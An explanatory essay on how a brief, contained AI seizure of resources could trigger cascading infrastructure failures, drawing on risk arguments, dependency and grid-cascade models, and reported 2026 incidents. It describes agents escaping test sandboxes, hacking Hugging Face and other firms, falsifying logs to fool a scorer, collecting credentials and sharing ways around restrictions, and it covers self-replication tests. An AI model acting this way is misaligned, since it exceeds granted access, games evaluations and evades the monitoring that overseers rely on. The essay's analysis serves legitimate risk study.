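# How a brief, partial AI seizure of resources could cause cascading failures

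## What a partial seizure is and how its damage could spread

A partial seizure is an episode in which an AI system gains unauthorised control of some resources, such as accounts, servers, money or a service, but not of society as a whole. A contained episode is one that people have ended, so the AI no longer controls what it took. In many cases containment would also stop the damage, but in some the damage might continue, because banks, power grids, telephone networks and ports depend on one another, and a fault in one of them can keep spreading after its cause is gone.

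In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an AI agent to match incoming and outgoing payments. The agent gains access that nobody meant it to have, and for six hours it controls one of the servers that a group of banks use to settle what they owe each other. It sends some payments that nobody ordered and holds back a much larger number. Engineers cut off its access by mid-afternoon, but the damage could still spread.

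Once the AI is switched off, quite possibly nothing of note happens. The banks restore that morning's records, reverse the false transfers and pay everyone by Friday. But the banks might instead be unable to tell the genuine payments from the false ones that afternoon, and freeze them all. A haulage firm then cannot buy diesel, and a food warehouse that relies on the firm misses its evening deliveries. Customers of a bank that the AI never touched hear the news and queue to withdraw their money. By then the AI plays no part in what is happening, so switching it off again would not stop the failures.

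### Carlsmith's two thresholds

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes a much-discussed argument about a different outcome, in which people fail to remove the AI. The argument has six premises about what happens by 2070. It becomes feasible to build AI systems that make plans, understand what gaining power would bring them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking or military strategy. People have strong incentives to build them. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but are still attractive to deploy. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and collectively cause more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning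 the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises hold at about 5%, a figure he called highly unstable, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

The fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, while the fifth requires permanent disempowerment. Many separate incidents could add up to a trillion dollars, and the AI systems responsible could cause that much damage and still lose. So a contained episode, or a series of them, could satisfy the fourth premise but could not by itself satisfy the fifth, because the AI no longer has the power it took. Any permanent disempowerment that followed would have to come about in another way.

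Carlsmith expects the worse outcome because a capable agent seeking power would actively work against the people trying to stop it. The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive, however severe. Radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but does not act to prevent the cleanup. He thinks AI systems that do not seek power may also cause a lot of harm, but the power they already have limits it, and they will not resist when people step in. He therefore finds it much harder to see why humans would fail to correct the problem before it reached an existential scale.

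A contained episode lies between the two. While it lasts, there is an agent that may resist. Afterwards there is only passive damage, which should make it more like the plane crash. Carlsmith's reassurance partly applies here, since a stalled payment system does not resist repair, and that counts for a lot. The other half of his reasoning fits less well, because passive damage can still grow. Where systems amplify a disturbance, the harm depends on what relies on the seized part, and only loosely on how much the AI held. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a related point about off switches, which is that stopping a component differs from stopping the process it is part of. Once other people and systems have acted on an AI's outputs, shutting it down may prevent further damage without undoing the earlier consequences.

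Whether AI systems seek power was largely a theoretical question when Carlsmith wrote. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong conceptual arguments but no public example of misaligned power-seeking. That finding now needs to be read alongside the agent incidents of 2026.

### Grades of lost control

Losing control of an AI could mean anything from a nuisance to the end of human self-government. In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, try to divide up this range. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI, and placed the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is for people to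 interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI from doing more and stopping the harmful process it has already begun.

The lowest grade, Deviation, covers events that do some harm but that people can easily stop. The Playbook's examples include a coding system that wiped a production database against explicit instructions. The grade's upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues based that limit on a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted the figure for inflation. The next grade, Bounded loss of control, covers major damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 concrete scenarios fall in this grade. In one scenario the Playbook uses to illustrate it, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow to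 a crawl, and people eventually take the systems offline, but recovery is slow. The other four of the 12 scenarios all end in human extinction and make up the top grade, Strict loss of control.

On this scale, a contained episode is a Deviation if its damage stays below a dollar threshold and Bounded if it does not. That threshold is about one seven-hundredth of the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, so an episode could be a national emergency and still fall far short of that premise.

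This placing is only approximate, because the Playbook's graph cannot show brief control that causes lasting damage. In the payment example, engineers have dealt with the first part of persistence (the AI can do nothing more), but the second part may remain high. Stix and colleagues had too little information to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same cost figure for both axes, which makes severity and persistence rise together. They do allow that a scenario can cascade from one grade to another.

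Persistence also does not measure recovery. The Playbook compares interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, and treats standing the fallen ones up again as a separate task. A blackout that ended within a day would score low on persistence even if it had ruined equipment that took years to replace.

### How one failure leads to another

A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each failure causes others or makes them more likely. The disturbance that starts the cascade is its trigger. For example, when a city closes a bridge, traffic moves to the next bridge and jams it, and drivers who turn away from that one jam a third. The queues at the other bridges may still be growing when the city reopens the first.

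*Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures* (Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche, 2008) uses "cascading" more narrowly, for a failure in one infrastructure that causes failures in a second. It separates this from an escalating failure, in which one failure makes an independent one worse or slower to repair. For example, snow on a road does not start a house fire, but it delays the fire engine. The paper's real example is the North American blackout of August 2003, where failed monitoring software prevented operators from confining a fault on the power lines. Escalation means that the harm in the payment example depends partly on luck, because the same frozen payments would do more harm in the week of an unrelated flood than in an ordinary week.

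In a common-mode failure, many parts fail at once because they share a weakness, not because one failure causes the next. For example, two alarm clocks plugged into the same socket both stop when the fuse blows. This can look like a cascade from outside, but the remedies differ. Separating the parts of a system can halt a cascade but doesn't fix a flaw that every part already contains. Laprie and colleagues note that the two also combine, since a common cause can start several cascades at once.

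How fast a failure spreads depends on coupling, a term that the sociologist Charles Perrow made central to the study of accidents after the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident. A tightly coupled system has little slack, stock or time between one part's failure and its effect on the next. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* lists the signs: the process cannot be delayed, its steps come in a fixed order, only one method will reach the goal, and substitutes exist only where designers planned for them. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a failed section from the rest. A university is loosely coupled because, if a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the students can read the chapter. *Normal Accidents*, on the US patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet, applies this distinction to health care: many health care organisations are complex, but only hospitals run processes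 that must finish within a certain time once they start.

Perrow argues that complex, tightly coupled systems, in which he includes banking and finance, will eventually have accidents that no amount of care can prevent. *Beyond Normal Accidents* finds limitations in that theory and offers a different approach to safety, but the idea of coupling doesn't depend on who is right. Perrow's own evidence suggests that most triggers don't end in disaster. The gas leak at Bhopal in India killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, but hundreds of chemical plants with similar potential had run for decades without a disaster on that scale. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None became a comparable catastrophe, because other conditions, such as a crowded neighbourhood or people with no warning, were missing. However, those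 releases happened at random times and places, and an agent that plans might choose when and where to act.

### Four kinds of dependency

A failure can spread from one system to another only through a connection between them. Some dependencies are one-way, such as a freezer's dependency on the power grid. Systems are interdependent when each depends on the other, as when the grid needs communications to control it and communications equipment needs electricity. CIPedia's *Interdependency*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, criticizes the literature for often treating dependency and interdependency as synonyms, though interdependency seldom occurs. Where it does occur, a failure can return to the system where it began.

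*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) divides these links into four kinds, which is the usual classification.

A physical dependency is a need for material output, as when a data centre needs electricity or a generator needs fuel. A cyber dependency is a need for information, as when a shop's working card terminal is useless until it receives a message from the bank. A geographic dependency comes from sharing a place. CIPedia's *Geographical Dependency* gives the example of telephone and power lines that cross the same bridge, so that losing the bridge cuts both. The fourth kind, logical dependency, covers all other links and usually runs through human decisions. One example is the depositors who queue outside an untouched bank even though no cable connects it to the seized server.

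A single failure can spread through several kinds of link at once. *Network resilience* (2020) reports that the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite stopped most pagers working and disrupted systems in finance and the emergency services. The review also reports that failures now spread between infrastructures more often, as operators add information systems to equipment that once ran without them.

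*Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* (Petit and Lewis, 2016) observes that, of the four kinds of dependency, most studies concentrate on physical and cyber links and, to a lesser extent, geographic ones. Logical dependencies end up in a catch-all category of "human factors" that assessments rarely include. This gap matters when judging a contained episode, because a complete map of cables, pipes and data links would have shown the missed diesel delivery but not the queue at the bank or the decision to freeze every payment.

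### Three claims and an identity

The argument that a brief seizure could do grave harm depends on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that an AI can seize something important, the second is that the disruption spreads beyond what the AI seized, and the third is that the harm lasts. An agent that breaks into a server is some evidence for the first claim but not for the second. A blackout that began with a fallen tree shows that disruption can spread, though it tells us little about AI. Neither example shows whether the people affected were back to normal a month later, which we would need to know to judge the third claim.

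"Does not heal" is too vague to test unless one specifies how much healing is meant. Reversible damage is harm that people undo within days or weeks, such as a false transfer that a bank cancels. Lasting damage, such as deaths, destroyed equipment and lost output, persists for years. Permanent damage, in the sense that matters for existential risk, is the loss of humanity's ability to recover or to govern itself. Deaths count as lasting damage because "permanent" here applies to humanity as a whole. Harm that takes some months to mend falls between the first two grades, but where one puts it matters much less than the distinction between lasting and permanent damage. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a failure to recover by some chosen date does not show that recovery has become impossible.

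They also supply the formula that connects catastrophe with permanence. In words, it is:

P(catastrophe leading to a permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − P(recovery given catastrophe))

If, to use invented numbers, a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening and humanity would recover from it 95% of the time, the chance of a catastrophe with a permanent outcome is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. This is the ordinary multiplication rule for probabilities, which holds whatever the facts are. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore call the formula an accounting identity and deny that it estimates a risk or proves a cause. Any evidence has to go into estimating the two probabilities being multiplied.

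"Recovery" is also shorthand for avoiding every permanent outcome: extinction, a collapse that nobody can reverse, and a permanent loss of human control over the future. Avoiding one of these does not make up for failing to avoid another, and extinction can only be prevented. The formula does not cover the possibility that humanity might lose control gradually, without a catastrophe, so Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for that.

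By the same rule, for catastrophes that begin with a partial seizure, P(catastrophe) is the chance of such a seizure multiplied by the chance that its effects then spread to catastrophic size. The three claims therefore correspond to three factors, and the second and third are conditional. The second depends on how often disturbances of the kind an AI would cause go on to spread, and the third on how well people recover from the resulting disasters. Past accidents may or may not be a good guide to how often such disturbances spread.

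The chance of recovery after a catastrophe can mislead on its own. Suppose a new safeguard prevents mostly the milder catastrophes, so that the chance of a catastrophe falls from the 2% above to 1%, and the chance of a permanent outcome falls from 0.1% to 0.08%. The chance of recovery after a catastrophe then drops from 95% to 92%, even though both catastrophes and permanent outcomes have become less likely.

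## What AI agents have taken control of so far

AI agents, which are AI models that can run commands and use software tools, have already seized parts of other organisations' computer systems. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems during tests. The best-documented case involved OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. People contained and ended it within weeks.

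### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) and meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. To measure the most the models could do, it also ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part.

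Some of the test's tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and many looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July they reached the internet through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software, and they began using the same service as a message board. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, using login credentials left exposed online and previously unreported flaws.

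About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In five days the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many agents already had the right answer but expected the scorer to check how they had found it. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

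According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. Then, between 13 and 19 July, they turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

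Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had reached the internet, and the company linked the alert to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

OpenAI could have acted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team had noticed an agent using an earlier message board in late May. Agents gained administrator control of the software service on 26 June and kept it until engineers took the service offline on 5 July. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped.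 Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's tools detected some of this, but the people responding did not grasp how much it mattered, so eleven days is an uncertain guide to how long another seizure would last.

OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or on the functioning or availability of its products. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models or datasets and found its published software clean, but the company was still checking whether the agents had reached partners' or customers' data. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Most of the known damage therefore seems to have been reversible. One exception is that agents copied some private test data into a public dataset, and nobody can be sure of recalling every copy.

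Neither company described a failure that spread to the businesses relying on Hugging Face. The incident is strong evidence that an AI can seize something important, at least if it is a cloud system, but it is no evidence that the disruption spreads. It is also little evidence against spreading, because the agents were trying to pass a test and had no reason to put Hugging Face out of action.

The outside investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days in total at OpenAI, took no payment, and received more than a thousand unedited transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the dates of its internal alerts come only from the company. The break-in is better supported because Hugging Face described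 it before OpenAI came forward.

### Was this power-seeking?

The July incident comes close to the public example of misaligned power-seeking that Hadshar could not find in 2023. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. In their recorded reasoning, agents often acknowledged that the attack went beyond what they were supposed to do, but continued. However, the attack's purpose was to get a better test score, which is very different from a plan to hold power over people.

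Some experts object to the word "rogue". In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argued that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, in sandboxes with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the episode negligence. They may well be right, but the agents still had control that nobody had given them, which is enough to support the first claim. The criticism does matter for predicting how often such episodes will happen, since careful isolation might have prevented this one. OpenAI also maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe.

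### Other breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) dated the earliest incident to April and named the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The test had asked them to find hidden information on a practice network. In a later post, Anthropic explained that it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet.

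According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a very low rate, but it is hard to interpret because many of those runs may have had no route to a real system. The failure to notice is more worrying, because an organisation can't remove an intruder it doesn't know about. Here the news came from Anthropic, months later in at least one case.

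According to headlines in ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a cybersecurity test, and Meta reported a similar breach of one external system.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied the same abilities in simulated networks. OpenAI (2026) cited the institute's finding in its first disclosure of the July incident: models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long attacks with many steps. OpenAI took the incident as a sign that this ability carries over to real systems. Simulated networks are useful for comparing models, but they contain only the defences their builders put in, and no business depends on them, so they can help with the first claim but not the other two. These tests can also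 go wrong. Anthropic's post mentions a separate incident that the institute reported while testing Mythos 5.

Almost all of these cases began with a developer asking a model to hack something, usually with safeguards off. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that attempted a hack during ordinary office work, without being asked to. On 8 May, during training, the agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online files it could not open. It tried to compromise the internal software service to get the files, but failed.

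OpenAI's agents also used public websites without permission. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) describes a little-used German programmers' wiki where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left roughly 18,000 posts, trading answers and ways around their restrictions. It also cites a Reuters report that researchers had linked OpenAI agents to hundreds of malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a public store of software that many programmers rely on. The RubyGems case is more relevant to cascading failures because other people's programs may install whatever such a store supplies.

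### Amodei's warning and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the next such swarm could do far more. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expected the scale to grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. That is less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, but more than a hundred times the upper limit of the Playbook's lowest grade. Amodei did not give a probability in that passage that a swarm would do this.

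Many security experts were unconvinced. Some doubted that anything could take over "the internet", since it consists of many separate networks. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Misra argued that diversity helps protect the internet, because its millions of routers come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems. The internet has no central switch, and engineers designed it to survive the loss of any part. In Sabin's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026), Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify made a similar objection and asked what "take over" would mean in practice.

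Computing power is another obstacle. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because it runs simple software on hijacked devices, but a swarm of AI agents also has to run the AI. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that this limits such a swarm, because a company that sells access to its models can watch for misuse and cut it off, and attackers who run freely available models must still pay for the computing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, added that the most capable models need huge data centres, and that few places in the world could host them. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas thinks the same shortage limits criminals.

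Critics also doubted the forecast itself. Amodei gave few specifics, and Sabin noted that he appeared to extrapolate from the Hugging Face agents, which had run without their usual safeguards. Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, called the idea far-fetched and complained that people can assert any number of such plots if they don't have to show how they could be carried out.

Anthropic responded to the point about computing in early October. It had tested medium-sized and smaller models, with up to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). The models could already do many of the separate tasks needed to copy themselves from machine to machine, and they spread across a simplified test network, but they struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic suggested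 that such models could pool the computing power of many cheap hijacked devices, and that small models could become able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the paper was interesting but detected "vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, of the University of Colorado Denver, worried that a self-copying program might improvise ways onto new devices, with no single place to shut it down. Jessica Ji, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the possibility made sense to consider but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

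The reply only partly answers the objection about computing. Thickstun had said in September that his doubts would weaken if there were evidence that one of these models could copy itself onto other systems, and Anthropic now has a little such evidence. But the models that might fit on cheap devices are much less capable than the largest ones, which need data centres. Anthropic raised the possibility that a replicator could close this gap by breaking into data centres, but this remains a conjecture. Anthropic's experiments also don't answer Misra's point about diversity, because a simplified test network leaves out most of that diversity.

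The case against an AI takeover of the internet is fairly strong, but most of it does not apply to the seizure of one important company. Critics of the takeover scenario accept that a partial seizure could do serious damage. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that a larger version of July's episode could be a disaster without involving the whole internet. He worries most about an industrial accident caused by an AI that nobody controls. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, thinks agents could have a global impact by compromising a few widely used software suppliers.

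### From office systems to physical equipment

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also doubts that agents could paralyse the internet, but he told CBS News that they might cut off a region's connections if they could hack a power station, or obtain an employee's credentials and order the station to shut down. At OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents reached only cloud and research computers, not power stations.

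Power stations, waterworks and ports run on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. At a water company, these computers open valves and start pumps, and are distinct from the office computers that hold email and bills. An agent in control of the email could read the pump manuals but not start a pump. To do that, it would have to reach a different network and then understand equipment that may be decades old and specific to that site.

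*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Australia's national science agency, argues that connecting general-purpose AI to infrastructure operators' work weakens the assumptions they have traditionally relied on: separated operational networks, stable procedures, systems that behave within known bounds, and decisions made at human speed. In its main example, a grid operator uses an AI assistant to help diagnose faults. Somebody has corrupted a source that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe. A tired engineer accepts the advice, which puts the grid under more strain even though no outsider has taken over the control system.

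That example is hypothetical, and the survey organises existing research without testing whether an AI can take over industrial equipment. Current evidence for the first claim is therefore much stronger for cloud systems than for operational technology. Physical services can still stop even if no AI controls the equipment. In the payment example, deliveries stopped although nothing was wrong with the lorries, and an operator may shut down working equipment as a precaution.

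An AI does not need to break into equipment or accounts that a company has deliberately connected it to. Automated programs place orders on financial exchanges, forecasting models predict electricity demand for grid operators, and logistics firms use software to plan routes. Trading programs act directly, whereas forecasts influence the people who act. Much of this software is built for a single job and could not plan a seizure. But Thapa and colleagues find that infrastructure organisations are adopting general-purpose models and agents faster than they are developing ways to check them. Some staff use AI tools without approval or any record, so it is hard for even the organisation to know how much it relies on them.

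### Four ways to disturb a system

An AI that controls part of a system, however it gained control, could disrupt whatever depends on that part in four main ways. It could withdraw a service, corrupt data, divert resources, or act faster than people can respond. The 2026 incidents include at least a small example of each.

AI agents can make a service unavailable by accident. On 4 July, the agents used OpenAI's internal software service so heavily that it went down, though there is no evidence that they intended this. The outage affected only the company's research systems. A similar overload at a bank or telephone company would affect customers.

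Corrupted data can do harm even when every machine appears to be working. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the record to show a different command from the one that had run. The changes were small, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. But investigators use the same records to work out what happened. A few false records among thousands could make the banks in the payment example freeze everything.

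The agents also diverted resources, which means using somebody else's money, equipment or accounts for their own ends. OpenAI reported that during the July incident the agents entered four accounts on four outside services, used one to relay their traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They also used computing power that OpenAI had provided for a test. The account owners may have lost very little, but a larger diversion could leave a hospital without computing capacity or a firm without the cash to pay its suppliers.

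Speed makes the other three harder to stop. After one agent posted a working attack method on 11 July, hundreds of others left what they were doing to use it. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period quickly joined in. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran a freely available model on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days.

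## How overload spreads through a power grid

The argument's second claim is that a disruption spreads beyond whatever an AI seized. Power grids are good for examining this claim because utilities record the minute each line fails and governments investigate the worst blackouts in detail.

A transmission grid is a mesh of high-voltage lines that join power stations to towns. Current divides among all the available lines, and most of it takes the paths that resist it least. Operators do not choose a route for each unit of electricity. When one line fails, the power stations keep generating and the towns keep consuming, so the failed line's current moves almost at once to the other lines.

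Some of those lines may now carry more than they can bear. A line heats up as its current rises, and the hot metal expands and sags. If the line touches a tree, current escapes to the ground, and a relay (an automatic protective switch) disconnects the line, or "trips" it. Relays can also trip a line simply because it is overloaded. The remaining lines then have to carry the power of two failed lines instead of one, and a third may trip. Sagging lines were an important contributor to the North American blackout of August 2003, according to Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*

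### How much spare capacity helps

The standard simple model of this process comes from Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*. They treat a grid as a set of nodes, such as power stations, joined by links. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of energy along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of shortest paths that run through it. Each node can handle its normal load plus a margin:

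capacity = (1 + α) × normal load

When a node fails, the shortest paths change and so do the loads. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too, and the calculation repeats until no node is overloaded.

The margin α is the extra load each part can take, as a fraction of its normal load. Suppose three identical lines share 300 megawatts (MW), each carrying 100 MW. If one fails, the other two must carry 150 MW each. With α = 0.2, each can carry only 120 MW, so both fail. Raising α to 0.5 lets each carry exactly 150 MW, and the cascade stops after one line. A second, unrelated failure would then put all 300 MW on the last line, which would need α = 2 to survive. Spare capacity costs money, so no utility can protect every line against every combination of failures.

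Motter and Lai found that the outcome depends heavily on which node fails first. They simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. Removing a random node usually did little damage. With 20% spare capacity at every node (α = 0.2), removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when every node's capacity was doubled (α = 1), more than 20% of the network was lost. On a map of the western United States grid, also with α = 1, losing one heavily loaded node left the largest connected piece at less than half the network's original size. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), a review, repeats the contrast between random and targeted failures. This contrast matters here because an agent that plans might choose its target.

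The next failure may also be far from the first. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applied the same rule to lines instead of nodes, with α = 0.5, and found overloads far from the failed line. Operators who watched only their own region could miss the connection.

### Counting failures with λ

A second model ignores the map and counts failures. The propagation rate, written λ, is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. The initial failures form the first generation, the failures they cause form the second, and so on, as in a family tree, which is why engineers call this a branching model. If λ is below 1, each generation is on average smaller than the one before, and the expected total is:

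initial failures × (1 + λ + λ² + …) = initial failures ÷ (1 − λ)

With three initial failures and λ = 0.5, the generations average 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, for a total of 6. With λ = 0.9, they average 3, 2.7, 2.43 and so on, for a total of 30, and with λ = 0.95 the total would be 60. If λ reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and a real cascade could continue until no equipment was left to trip. These totals are averages, so many cascades would stop at the first three failures and a few would go far beyond 30.

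An intruder could therefore make a blackout worse without breaking anything. If it ran lines closer to their limits, α would shrink and each failure would be more likely to overload another line. If it hid from operators which lines had failed, they could not reduce the strain before the next one tripped. Suppose either change raised λ from 0.5 to 0.9. A storm that brought down the same three lines would then lead to an average of 30 failures instead of 6, and investigators looking for sabotaged equipment would find none. Removing the intruder should lower λ again once the loading and alarms returned to normal, but this would help only if no cascade had already started.

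### What outage records show

Real grids usually have a λ well below those in the example. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, used 14 years of records from a large North American utility, covering 10,942 automatic outages on 614 lines. They began a new cascade whenever an hour passed without another outage, and a new generation whenever more than a minute passed. By this method λ was 0.28, so an initial outage led on average to about 1.4 outages, including itself. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84% never got beyond the first generation. (Many of these were single outages, which in ordinary speech nobody would call a cascade, but omitting them would make the grid look more fragile than it is.)

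λ was 0.13 in cascades with no weather-related outages and 0.55 in cascades with at least one. Dobson and colleagues warn that the higher figure may be misleading, because a storm can bring down several lines within an hour without any of them affecting the rest. Their method counts such common-mode failures as spreading. The way they sorted the cascades probably widens the gap too, because a cascade with many outages is more likely to include a weather-related one.

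An intruder would thus have to raise λ a great deal to reach 0.9, and would also need a failure to occur while λ was high. The records contain about 480 cascades a year, counting single outages as cascades. If initial failures were spread evenly over the year, a six-hour intrusion, like the one in the payment example, would have roughly a one-in-four chance of coinciding with at least one. The chance would be higher in a storm, and higher still if the intruder caused the first failure itself.

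Line outages are also only part of a blackout. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) counted failed lines, disconnected customers and isolated parts of the network together, and found that the system was closer to the point where cascades sustain themselves than any one count suggested. Its data came from simulations of a small test network, so it suggests that 0.28 may be too low but doesn't provide a better number.

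Large cascades are rare, but more common than they would be if λ were always 0.28. When λ is constant and well below 1, the probability of a cascade falls very quickly as its size increases. The sizes of real blackouts instead have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability falls much more slowly. In their review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues report that blackout sizes follow an approximate power law, in which each tenfold increase in size divides the frequency by a roughly constant factor. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage* (2018) found another heavy-tailed pattern in line outages. In the data from Dobson and colleagues, more than five lines failed in 0.2% of initial events but in 2.7% of completed cascades.

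One plausible reason is that λ rises far above its average during a few bad hours. Some researchers also suspect that grids drift towards the critical point by themselves. Valdez and colleagues call this a conjecture, and point out that some similar models produce mostly very small and very large blackouts, with few in between. Whichever is right, the average size of blackouts is a poor guide to how large the worst one could be.

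### North America, August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 took over an hour to develop and then a few minutes to spread. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), it began in northern Ohio, in the area served by the utility FirstEnergy. At 14:14 FirstEnergy's computers began to fail, and its operators lost the alarms that signal when a line trips.

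Between 15:05 and 15:57 three of the company's 345-kilovolt lines failed one after another. Power moved onto the smaller 138-kilovolt lines, and from 15:39 that network began to collapse too. At 16:05:57 the large line between Sammis and Star also tripped, and the failure then spread beyond Ohio. By 16:10:38 lines and power stations had tripped across Michigan, and Ohio had separated from Pennsylvania. Seven seconds later the north-east broke away from the rest of the eastern grid, and by 16:12 it had split into several pieces.

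The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The estimated cost in the United States was $4 billion to $10 billion. That is above the $1.4 billion limit of the Playbook's lowest grade but far below Carlsmith's $1 trillion figure. Canada lost a net 18.9 million hours of work.

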